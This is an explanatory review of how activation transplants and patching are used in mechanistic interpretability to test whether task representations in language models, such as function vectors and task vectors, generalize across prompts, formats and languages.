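# Cross-context activation transplants as a test of whether interpretability findings generalize

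## How activation transplants work and what they test

In an activation transplant, a researcher copies some of the numbers that a neural network computes while processing one text and inserts them into the network while it processes another. Most of these experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow.

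Interpretability findings tend to come from narrow sets of prompts. A team might study how a model gives *cold* as the opposite of *hot* on a few hundred prompts with the same layout, and identify a handful of internal components that produce the answer. Those components may not do the same job when the question is in French or is multiple choice. Researchers can test this fairly directly by moving the model's internal state from one kind of prompt to the other.

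### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its later models. A transformer language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts run transplants. Each token has a position in the text, and the model assigns it a long vector of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. Any vector that the network computes at a given layer and position is an activation.

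Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions: as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, the head takes in the vectors at the current and earlier positions, weights them, and adds the result to the vector at the current one. Heads have no access to later positions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

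$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Later work generally credits this picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since every component only ever adds to the stream, its state at any layer equals the initial token vector plus everything that the components have added so far, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls it the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

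Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer and position replaces everything the model has computed there up to that point. Replacing the output of one head changes only one of the terms that add up to the residual stream. In both cases, the change can affect only later layers, at the same position and the positions after it. Earlier positions keep their original contents, and heads in later layers can still copy information from them, so a patched run nearly always mixes information from two texts.

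After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Many transplants concern in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt and performs it without any change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty". The prompt doesn't name the task, so by the final token the model must have inferred that the paired words are opposites. Many researchers have tried to extract and transplant the internal state that results from this inference.

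### Three runs of the model

The basic procedure is activation patching, and it takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. The model's answer is "Paris".
2. The researcher runs the model on a recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The answer is "Rome".
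3. The researcher runs the recipient prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrites the activation with the stored one from the donor run. The rest of the computation then proceeds from the altered value.

If the third run yields "Paris", the inserted activation carried information that separates the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. In one example, Lincroft and colleagues inserted the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" into a Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and position, or every head, to map where the swaps affect the prediction. Other authors call the donor prompt the clean or source prompt, and the recipient the corrupted, destination, base or target prompt.

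The two prompts are deliberately almost identical. Both are in English, state a fact, and call for a place name. The parts of the model that handle these shared features run the same way on both prompts, so a swap does not affect them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Pairing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing "The Colosseum is in" with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal any component that registers "the answer is a country", because that is true of both prompts.

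There are two ways to insert the material. The first is replacement. Let $P_{\text{recipient}}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $y$ on the unaltered recipient prompt, and $P_{\text{patched}}(y)$ the probability after the researcher replaces the output of head $a_{\ell j}$ with $\bar a_{\ell j}$. Opiełka and colleagues define the effect of the replacement as the difference

$$P_{\text{patched}}(y) - P_{\text{recipient}}(y)$$

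The bar marks an average over many donor prompts. Averaging removes what is specific to any one donor and keeps what the donors share, which could equally be the task or the prompt layout.

The other way is addition. The researcher builds a vector $v$ from donor activations, multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$, and adds it to the residual stream:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Replacement erases the recipient's activation at the chosen location. Addition keeps that activation and adds a vector to it, so the original activation still affects the result. Researchers choose the strength of the addition, which matters when comparing papers. Opiełka and colleagues tried a range of strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best setting for each model, so their figures show a near-best case for each vector. Replacement and addition both count as transplants here, provided that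 donor and recipient differ in wording, format, language or task.

### Measuring the effect

Patched runs usually land somewhere between the two originals, so researchers need a scale. A common one is the log-odds of the donor's answer against the recipient's, which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. The recovery fraction then expresses how much of the distance from recipient to donor the patch has covered:

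$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{recipient}}}{L_{\text{donor}} - L_{\text{recipient}}}$$

In an invented example, the log-odds of "Paris" over "Rome" are 4 on the donor prompt, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome". On the recipient prompt they are −2, so "Rome" is about seven times as likely as "Paris". After the patch they are 2.5. The recovery fraction is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch left the recipient's log-odds unchanged, and 1 means it brought them to the donor's value. Zhang and Nanda normalize logit differences in the same way. The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, for instance when a patch moves the log-odds past the donor's value.

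Papers use "recovery fraction" for different measures, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) switches a head off, then restores its own activation from the same prompt, and divides the damage repaired by the damage done. A high value means that restoring the head's output repairs most of the damage caused by removing it. The fraction doesn't measure whether that output works in another prompt.

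A patch can produce a positive recovery fraction on the log-odds scale just by breaking the computation. If the model no longer prefers either city, the log-odds go to 0, and with the invented numbers above the recovery fraction is 2 / 6, or 0.33, even though the patch transferred nothing about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise looking at the score of each answer separately. They still trust the logit difference most among the usual measures. Probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold, so adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the top answer.

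That last property can be useful, though, if the claim is that the model now does something different. With the same invented figures, a patch that moved the log-odds from −2 to −0.5 would score a recovery of 0.25, but the model would still prefer "Rome". Quirke counts a transplant as a success only if the order of the answers changes, and treats a shift in the scores alone as evidence that the patch affects the model without carrying the computation over.

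### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior of interest, and a corrupted prompt, where a small edit has removed that behavior. A researcher can insert a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, given everything else in the recipient. Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behavior.

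Restoring activations and corrupting them can give different answers about the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which component C fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, and the same is true in reverse, so restoring one component at a time finds only C. Corrupting either A or B breaks the circuit, which reveals that both matter. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring either one works, but corrupting either one has no visible effect because the other still activates C. Real models contain circuits of this second kind. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then replace part of its contribution, about 70% in one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

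Another of their examples shows that restoring one activation can be sufficient to recover an answer even when earlier components helped compute it. In an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", but the head still matters because the neuron used the information it copied to produce that output during the clean run. In general, an activation from a late layer is more likely to pass a sufficiency test than one from an early layer, and it may pass simply because it already contains the finished answer.

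The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. One method swaps the key words for similar ones, as with the two landmarks. Another adds random noise to the vectors of those words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, patching groups of five neighboring MLP layers. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With word swaps, the peak was hardly visible, and across group sizes the noise method gave peaks two to five times as high. They tentatively attribute the difference to noise putting the network into states that ordinary text never produces. Transplants carry a similar risk, since an activation from one kind of prompt may be unusual in another.

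Most transplants across contexts are restoring experiments, in which the researcher inserts an activation into a run that lacks the behavior and checks whether the behavior appears. These experiments test whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behavior. A successful one doesn't show whether the model needs that activation when it does the task on its own.

### Where the method comes from

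Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, traces an effect through an intermediate variable called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a patient directly and also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, a mediator with its own effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and output. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of that change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". This indirect effect is what a patching experiment measures, with "The man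 said that" as the donor. They also measured the direct effect by changing the word while holding the neuron at its old value. Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with and without an intervention, whereas they cannot observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug.

In the same year, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention, which replaces the vector at one location with the vector that a different input creates there. What was new was using an algorithm to predict the result in advance. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the logic with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two digits and stores their sum at location $L_1$. If this is right,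 inserting the vector at $L_1$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The recipient's own answer is 6 and the donor's is 15, so a result of 12 can hardly arise from copying the donor's output. This makes it much better evidence for the hypothesis than a shift toward the donor's answer would be.

The test gave a more qualified result on a trained network. The 2020 study used BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a word becomes more general or more specific (*elms* and *trees*, for instance). At the most promising location, they made about seven million swaps, one for every pair of sentences in the dataset. They found several groups of sentences within which every swap had the predicted result, and the largest held 98 examples. Such groups would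 almost never arise by chance. But the largest included only 13 of the dataset's 69 specific terms, so even this early study raised the question of how far a swap generalizes. Geiger, Richardson and Potts caution that their search was not exhaustive and that larger groups may exist.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that some authors now also use "activation patching" for ablations, which overwrite an activation with zeros or an average, and for other edits of the hidden vectors. They suggest keeping "interchange intervention" for the exact swap. They also show that mediation analysis is a special case of their theory of how a simple algorithm can describe a network.

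### From near-identical prompts to different contexts

Patching between near-identical prompts locates the parts of a model that handle one difference in one setting. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that its conclusions apply only to the distribution of prompts used. In an in-context example, Opiełka and colleagues pair the clean prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" with the corrupted prompt "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", where the word pairs no longer share a relation. If patching a head's activation from the clean prompt into the corrupted one restores "Dirty", the head has supplied something that the scrambled examples lack. But because both prompts have the same arrows, language and final word, this experiment cannot show whether the head carries "opposites" or something like "opposites, as the next item in an English list with arrows".

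A transplant across contexts varies what the minimal pair holds constant. The table lists the main dimensions, with made-up prompts for the antonym task.

| What changes | Donor prompt | Recipient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | hot → cold, big → small, clean → | early → late, full → empty, rich → |
| Template | hot → cold, big → small, clean → | The opposite of "clean" is |
| Answer format | A list that calls for a word | A question with lettered options |
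| Language | hot → cold, big → small, clean → | chaud → froid, grand → petit, propre → |
| Modality | Examples in words | Examples in pictures, for a model that accepts both |
| Number of examples | Five | Two, or none |
| Task | Antonyms | Translation into French |

Some of these dimensions are more demanding tests than others, and changing one can also change another. A new template may alter the number of tokens, and a different answer format changes the correct first token (to a letter or a bracket instead of a word). Opiełka and colleagues used five examples in their open-ended prompts and three in their multiple-choice ones to save computation, so any comparison between those two formats in their data also compares different numbers of examples.

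Crossing contexts creates two technical problems that minimal pairs avoid. The first is where to put the activation. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" match almost word for word, but the tokens in a list of word pairs have no natural counterparts in a French multiple-choice question. A common solution is to take activations from the donor's last token and insert them at the recipient's last token, since the model is about to produce its answer at both positions. The second problem is what to count as success. If the donor ends in "hot →" and the recipient in "clean →", the right output is "dirty", the result of applying the donor's task to the recipient's word. An output of "cold" would be wrong because it would mean the patch had transferred the donor's answer. As in the example with the three digits, neither run need have produced the right output before the patch. The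 recovery fraction needs a donor run with the same query as a reference point, and here there is none, so many papers report the raw change in the probability of the expected answer.

### Write and override settings

Whether the recipient already specifies a task affects results as much as the choice of wording or language. In a write setting, the recipient leaves the task open and the inserted activation supplies it. The recipient is usually a zero-shot prompt, which contains a query such as "clean →" but no examples. In an override setting, the recipient already specifies a different task, for example by giving examples of translation into French, and the inserted activation has to replace that task.

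Quirke added the same function vector, an extracted representation of a task, to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two kinds of prompts. In prompts that left a comparison task underspecified, the vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. In the override test, where prompts explicitly cued the opposite task, the rate was 0.00 with and without the vector. The vector held usable information about the task, but someone who ran only the override test would have concluded that it did not. A plausible reason for the failure is that the patch does not change the competing cue at earlier positions, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve it.

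Some recipients fall in between. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with three examples of one relation, such as antonymy, followed by two of English-to-French translation and then a query. Without intervention, the models tended to follow the more recent examples. For the query "salty", the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. An antonym vector must overcome the translation examples, but the three antonym examples already in the prompt also favor its answer. A positive result here is therefore a weaker form of override than a positive result in a recipient with no trace of the donor's task.

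### The inference under test

In a transplant, a researcher takes an activation that has a certain effect in one context and moves it to a different context. If it has the same effect there, the argument goes, the effect does not depend on the features that changed, and the mechanism is abstract. Quirke calls this property "interventional generalizability" and regards it as a stronger claim than saying that a component matters for a behavior, that one can read task information from it, or that its activation repairs damage within the same prompt.

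A claim that a representation is abstract needs to specify which changes it can withstand. A successful transplant from one set of English word pairs to another supports invariance to content words, meaning that the representation works whichever words surround it, but doesn't test whether it would work in French. A representation could also survive a change of language but fail when the answer format changes, or work at reduced strength in both cases.

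The argument also depends on the transplant having the same effect for the right reason. Suppose an antonym vector makes the model output "dirty" after "clean". If "dirty" appeared in none of the donor prompts, the answer was not carried over from them. But the vector could still have worked by making the recipient resemble a word list in general, with the model's ordinary associations supplying the opposite. To rule that out, the researcher needs to compare the vector's effect with that of a matched control, such as a vector from prompts with the same layout but a different task.

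## The case that transplants reveal abstract task representations

On the most ambitious reading, activation transplants expose a representation of the task itself. A model given "hot → cold, big → small" would form an internal state meaning roughly "give the opposite", and later layers would apply that state to whatever word comes next. Copying the state into a prompt without examples should then make the model produce opposites there too.

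Three research groups reported transplants of this kind in 2023, each using a different part of the network: the output of an MLP, the whole residual stream at one token, and the summed outputs of a few attention heads. The models they used are small by current standards. Later studies have confirmed some of their findings and found limits to others.

### A capital-city update among random words

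Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, first tracked how GPT2-Medium's answer changed across its 24 layers. After each layer, they converted the residual stream at the last token into token scores, as if that layer were the final one. In one prompt, which asked for the capital of Poland after a worked example about Somalia, the top-ranked token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The MLP at layer 19 caused the switch by adding its output to the residual stream.

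If that output amounts to "replace a country with its capital", it should do the same to other countries in other texts. To test this, the researchers saved the vector from a single ordinary prompt and substituted it for the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition normally leads the model to predict "China" next, and nothing in the string hints at capital cities. With the substitution, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. They did the same with a vector that capitalizes words and one that puts verbs into the past tense.

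The correct answer became the model's top prediction in 21.3% of cases for world capitals, 53.5% for capitalization and 7.8% for the past tense. In many other cases it rose in the ranking without reaching the top, and the typical rank of the correct capital improved from about tenth to about third. Merullo and colleagues described this as evidence of "cross-context abstraction". The most common failure was that the vector had no real effect, as with about 37% of world capitals. Occasionally the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters, capitalization transferred well but the other two tasks gave weaker results.

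The researchers also saw no sign of the mechanism for relations in which several inputs share an answer, such as country and official language, and it played little part when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. The vector acts late in the model. By layer 19, the model has presumably worked out from the worked example that it should name a capital, and the MLP carries out that step. The experiment does not show where the model represents the task between reading the example and answering.

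### A single vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. Write $S$ for the examples in the prompt, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model. Their hypothesis is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

In the first stage, $\mathcal{A}$, the early layers compress the examples into a task vector $\theta$. In the second, $f$, the later layers apply $\theta$ to the query without going back to the examples. An ordinary run cannot confirm this, because attention gives the last token access to both the examples and the query at every layer. The vector might depend on the query, and the later layers might still be reading the examples. The experiment closes both routes:

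1. The researcher runs a donor prompt that has the examples but ends in a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and stores the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. The real query, "Corn", is not in this prompt, so the stored vector cannot contain anything about it.
2. The recipient prompt is just "Corn →". It has no examples for the later layers to consult.
3. At layer $L$, the researcher overwrites the state at the recipient's arrow with the stored vector and lets the run continue. If the model answers "Yellow", its information about the task came through the vector.

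The team chose $L$ on separate development data, and the best layer was an intermediate one in every model. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

Hendel and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 tasks in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks covered letter and list manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. On average, the models with the transplant kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. The same recipients without the transplant reached only 10–20%. Most of what the examples contributed on these tasks therefore fits into one vector at one position.

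Individual results vary widely around the averages. In GPT-J, the vector for "next letter of the alphabet" scored 1.00, above the 0.86 that the model scored with the examples themselves. The vector for "previous letter" scored only 0.36, but the model also did poorly on this task with examples (0.42). Translation from English to Spanish in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, is a clearer failure, since the model scored 0.26 with the vector and 0.76 with examples. LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list with 0.96 accuracy without examples or a vector, so success with the vector on that task is weak evidence of a task representation.

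A second experiment put the vector in competition with real examples. The recipient now contained examples of one task, and the researchers inserted the vector for another:

- With examples that called for the next letter, the vector for uppercasing produced the uppercase letter with an accuracy of 0.77.
- With examples that called for the last item of a list, the vector for "first item" produced the first item with an accuracy of 0.78.
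- With examples that called for the past tense, the vector for the gerund ("go → going") produced the gerund with an accuracy of 0.95.

Without the transplant, the models followed the examples with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.96, so they can rarely have given the other task's answer on their own. The transplant's effect is strong evidence for abstract task representations, since later layers could still read the examples. In Quirke's override test, by contrast, a function vector never displaced the task that the prompt asked for. One likely reason for the difference is that Hendel and colleagues overwrote the whole state at the last token, including whatever the model had inferred there about the competing task, while Quirke added a vector and left that state in place.

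Overwriting makes the result harder to interpret, however, because the inserted state contains everything the donor run had computed at that position, which may include the layout of the prompt as well as the task. The experiment shows that the vector does not depend on a particular query or on having the examples in the recipient prompt, but it does not test a change of format, since the donor and recipient prompts used the same arrows. The team also notes that its tasks were simple and had single-token answers.

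### How Todd and colleagues built function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that supply the task information. They began with a cruder transplant, much like that of Hendel and colleagues. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the result at layer 12 of GPT-J. With this addition, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time on prompts without examples. To get a stronger vector, they turned to attention heads, because these are the parts of the network that can move information from the examples to the last token. Their method has six steps.

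**Averaging the heads.** For each task $t$, they ran about 100 prompts with ten examples each, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. For every head $j$ in every layer $\ell$, they averaged the output at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Other recipient prompts keep the examples' words and layout but shuffle the labels, as in "hot → small, big → dirty, fast → cold", so the model can no longer reliably infer the relation.

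To measure each head's effect, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt and replaced that head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE), which is the replacement effect defined earlier. If a shuffled prompt ends with "clean" and the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 10% to 14%, the head's CIE on that prompt is 0.04.

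To select heads, they averaged each head's CIE over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks the model could do (18 for GPT-J), then kept the highest-scoring heads. They kept ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Even the best head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 5 percentage points on average.

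**Summing.** The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task. Only the averages differ.

Finally, they added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). Adding the sum at one layer is a simplification, because the selected heads sit in several layers, but adding each head's average at its own layer worked about equally well overall.

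The shuffled prompts control for format when selecting heads. They already have the layout of a question-and-answer list, so a head that supplied only the layout would do little to restore the right answer. But this control only affects which heads go into the vector. Each selected head still contributes its full average output on the donor prompts, including the part that reflects their format.

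Later work supports the choice of heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used the same measure to rank heads on 26 tasks, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then disabled the top heads by fixing their outputs at an average value, and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks. Accuracy fell more than when they disabled induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Many researchers had considered induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. The gap was wider in larger models and nearly absent in the smallest, which had 70 million parameters. Heads picked by Todd and colleagues' measure are thus important for in-context learning on tasks not used to select them. This result does not show whether the heads' outputs keep their meaning in a different kind of prompt.

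### Function vectors in unfamiliar prompts

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in several kinds of recipients. In the table below, the first six rows are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. The last three rows cover only antonyms.

| Recipient prompt | Model | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector |
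|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone, donor's template | GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Query alone, donor's template | Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled examples, donor's template | GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Shuffled examples, donor's template | Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Query alone, 20 other templates | GPT-J | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| Shuffled examples, 20 other templates | GPT-J | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| The word "x", means | GPT-J | 1.5% | 55.2% |
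| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | GPT-J | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | GPT-J | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The averages over tasks and templates include only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt. A score of 57.5% therefore means that the model answered 57.5% of those queries correctly with the vector, and its accuracy over all queries would be lower wherever the model is weak. The filter makes sense for measuring how much of an existing ability the vector captures. Todd and colleagues also ran the zero-shot tests on GPT-J without the filter, and accuracy dropped slightly on a few tasks.

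The vectors worked better for some tasks than for others. In one set of zero-shot runs on GPT-J, accuracy ranged from 19.7% for the past tense to 83.2% for capital cities. Across 34 further tasks, accuracy averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. For a few, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews, the vector had little effect in GPT-J.

The 20 templates are the study's most direct test of abstraction. The donor prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. The new templates used labels such as "Input:" and "Output:", or "x:" and "f(x):", or an arrow, with different spacing and line breaks. The vector clearly still worked with the new templates, but in the zero-shot case it lost about a third of its effect, with the gain shrinking from 52 percentage points to about 34. Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar to those with the original template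 apart from a higher variance, which is generous for the zero-shot case. All 20 templates still present an input followed by a slot for the output.

Ordinary sentences are further from the donor prompts. Here the researchers added the vector at the last token of the sentence and at every token the model generated, and they counted a run as correct if the antonym appeared within five tokens. These scores are not directly comparable with the zero-shot ones, which depend only on the next token. Still, a model that almost never produced antonyms in these sentences did so about half the time or more with the vector added. The last sentence in the table is a prompt for a synonym. Given "injure", GPT-J continued with "harm" without the vector and "heal" with it. The prompt's wording opposes the vector's effect, but much more weakly than a list of examples of another task would.

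The other five vectors also worked in sentences, but their results varied more, from 16.1% for the past tense after "When I think of x, I usually" to 97.8% for capitalization in a sentence about looking a word up in a dictionary. With the French vector, the model sometimes went beyond the task shown in the examples and continued in French after translating the word.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

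If a vector represents a task, arithmetic on vectors might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item (Italy), giving the capital of the first item (Rome) and copying the last item (France). From these they built a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

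$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

Subtracting "copy the first item" from "capital of the first item" should leave something like "take the capital", which the sum then combines with "use the last item". The accuracies in GPT-J, this time over all queries without the filter, included a clear success and a clear failure:

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples | Vector built by arithmetic |
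|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalize the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For capitals, the model was nearly twice as accurate with the constructed vector as with ten examples of the combined task. None of the donor prompts had demonstrated that task, so the result is hard to explain as a copy of something in them. For French, the constructed vector did worse than the extracted one, and both did far worse than the examples. Across the eight combinations the researchers tried in GPT-J, the constructed vector did better than the extracted one on seven, but better than the examples on only three.

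Success also depended on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the constructed vector for capitals scored 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the extracted vector. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the constructed vector scored 0.94. Translation into French was poor in both models, at 0.12 and 0.17, although they scored 0.75 and 0.84 when given examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work where selecting a word from the context and transforming it involve separate mechanisms. That would fit the successes, but it does not explain why composition fails for French translation when it works for capitals.

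*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) reports a related test that uses trained vectors instead of vectors taken from the model's own activations. Adding a vector for antonyms to one for English-to-French translation gave competitive results on producing the French antonym, although training a vector directly on that task worked better. Since training can shape a vector to suit addition, this result is weaker evidence about how models represent tasks on their own.

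### From portability to abstraction

A vector can make a model perform a task in a new prompt without representing the task. It might carry over an answer from the original prompt, make typical answer words more likely, or shift every word by a fixed amount toward its paired word. Much of the case for abstraction is evidence against these simpler explanations.

The easiest explanation to rule out is that the vectors carry over an answer, because they work on queries that were not in the donor prompts. A more plausible explanation is that they promote typical answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the function vector for capital cities directly into token scores, the top tokens included Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. But adding the vector to a prompt about Syria raised the log-probability of the correct answer, "Damascus", by 4.9, more than twice the increase for "London" (2.2) or "Paris"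 (2.1). Rebuilding function vectors from their output vocabulary alone also recovered only part of their effect.

Todd and colleagues dealt with the fixed shift by a short proof. Suppose that adding some vector $v$ to the representation of a word always gives the representation of its antonym. For a pair of antonyms $w$ and $w'$, this would require

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

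If adding a vector $v$ turned a word $w$ into a second word, and adding it again turned the second word back into $w$, then $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words would have to be the same. Longer cycles have the same problem. A shift that turned each day of the week into the next would return to its starting point after seven steps, so it too would have to be zero. But the "next item" function vector led GPT-J from Sunday to Monday and from December to January, so it cannot be working as a fixed shift between words.

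The layers at which function vectors work also suggest that they represent tasks abstractly. Their effect is strongest in the early and middle layers and falls to almost nothing in the late ones. A vector that acted directly on the output words should work just as well near the end. The drop suggests that middle layers have to process the vector, and Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in programming, a short name that calls a longer piece of code. The MLP vectors of Merullo and colleagues work best in late layers instead, and the researchers liken them to the fixed shifts between words found in older language models. The two studies may therefore have transplanted different stages of the same process, with function vectors calling for an operation and the MLP vectors performing it.

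It is less clear how much of a task fits into one vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the donor prompt. They derived this for a simplified transformer that can learn only a rank-one map from one example, meaning a matrix $W$ whose outputs all lie on a single line. Such a map cannot perform most two-way tasks, where $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ would have to lie on that line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ a second time gives $x = c^2 x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the map can swap two words only if their vectors are identical or exact opposites.

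The prediction held up in Llama-7B. When Dong and colleagues gave the model ten examples that switched the case of letters in both directions ("a → A, B → b"), it answered every query correctly. The task vector from such prompts scored 0.55, close to chance, because the model could produce the right letter but did not reliably choose the right case. Vectors from prompts that switched case in only one direction scored 0.91 and 0.99. The model had inferred the rule "switch the case" from the examples, but the vector did not carry it. Antonyms were an exception, since the vector scored 0.73 and the examples 0.83, as the theory allows if the model represents antonyms as something like opposite directions. This is consistent with the proof about fixed shifts, because reversing a direction is not a shift. Antonyms, the leading example in much of this literature, are therefore an unusually favorable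 case.

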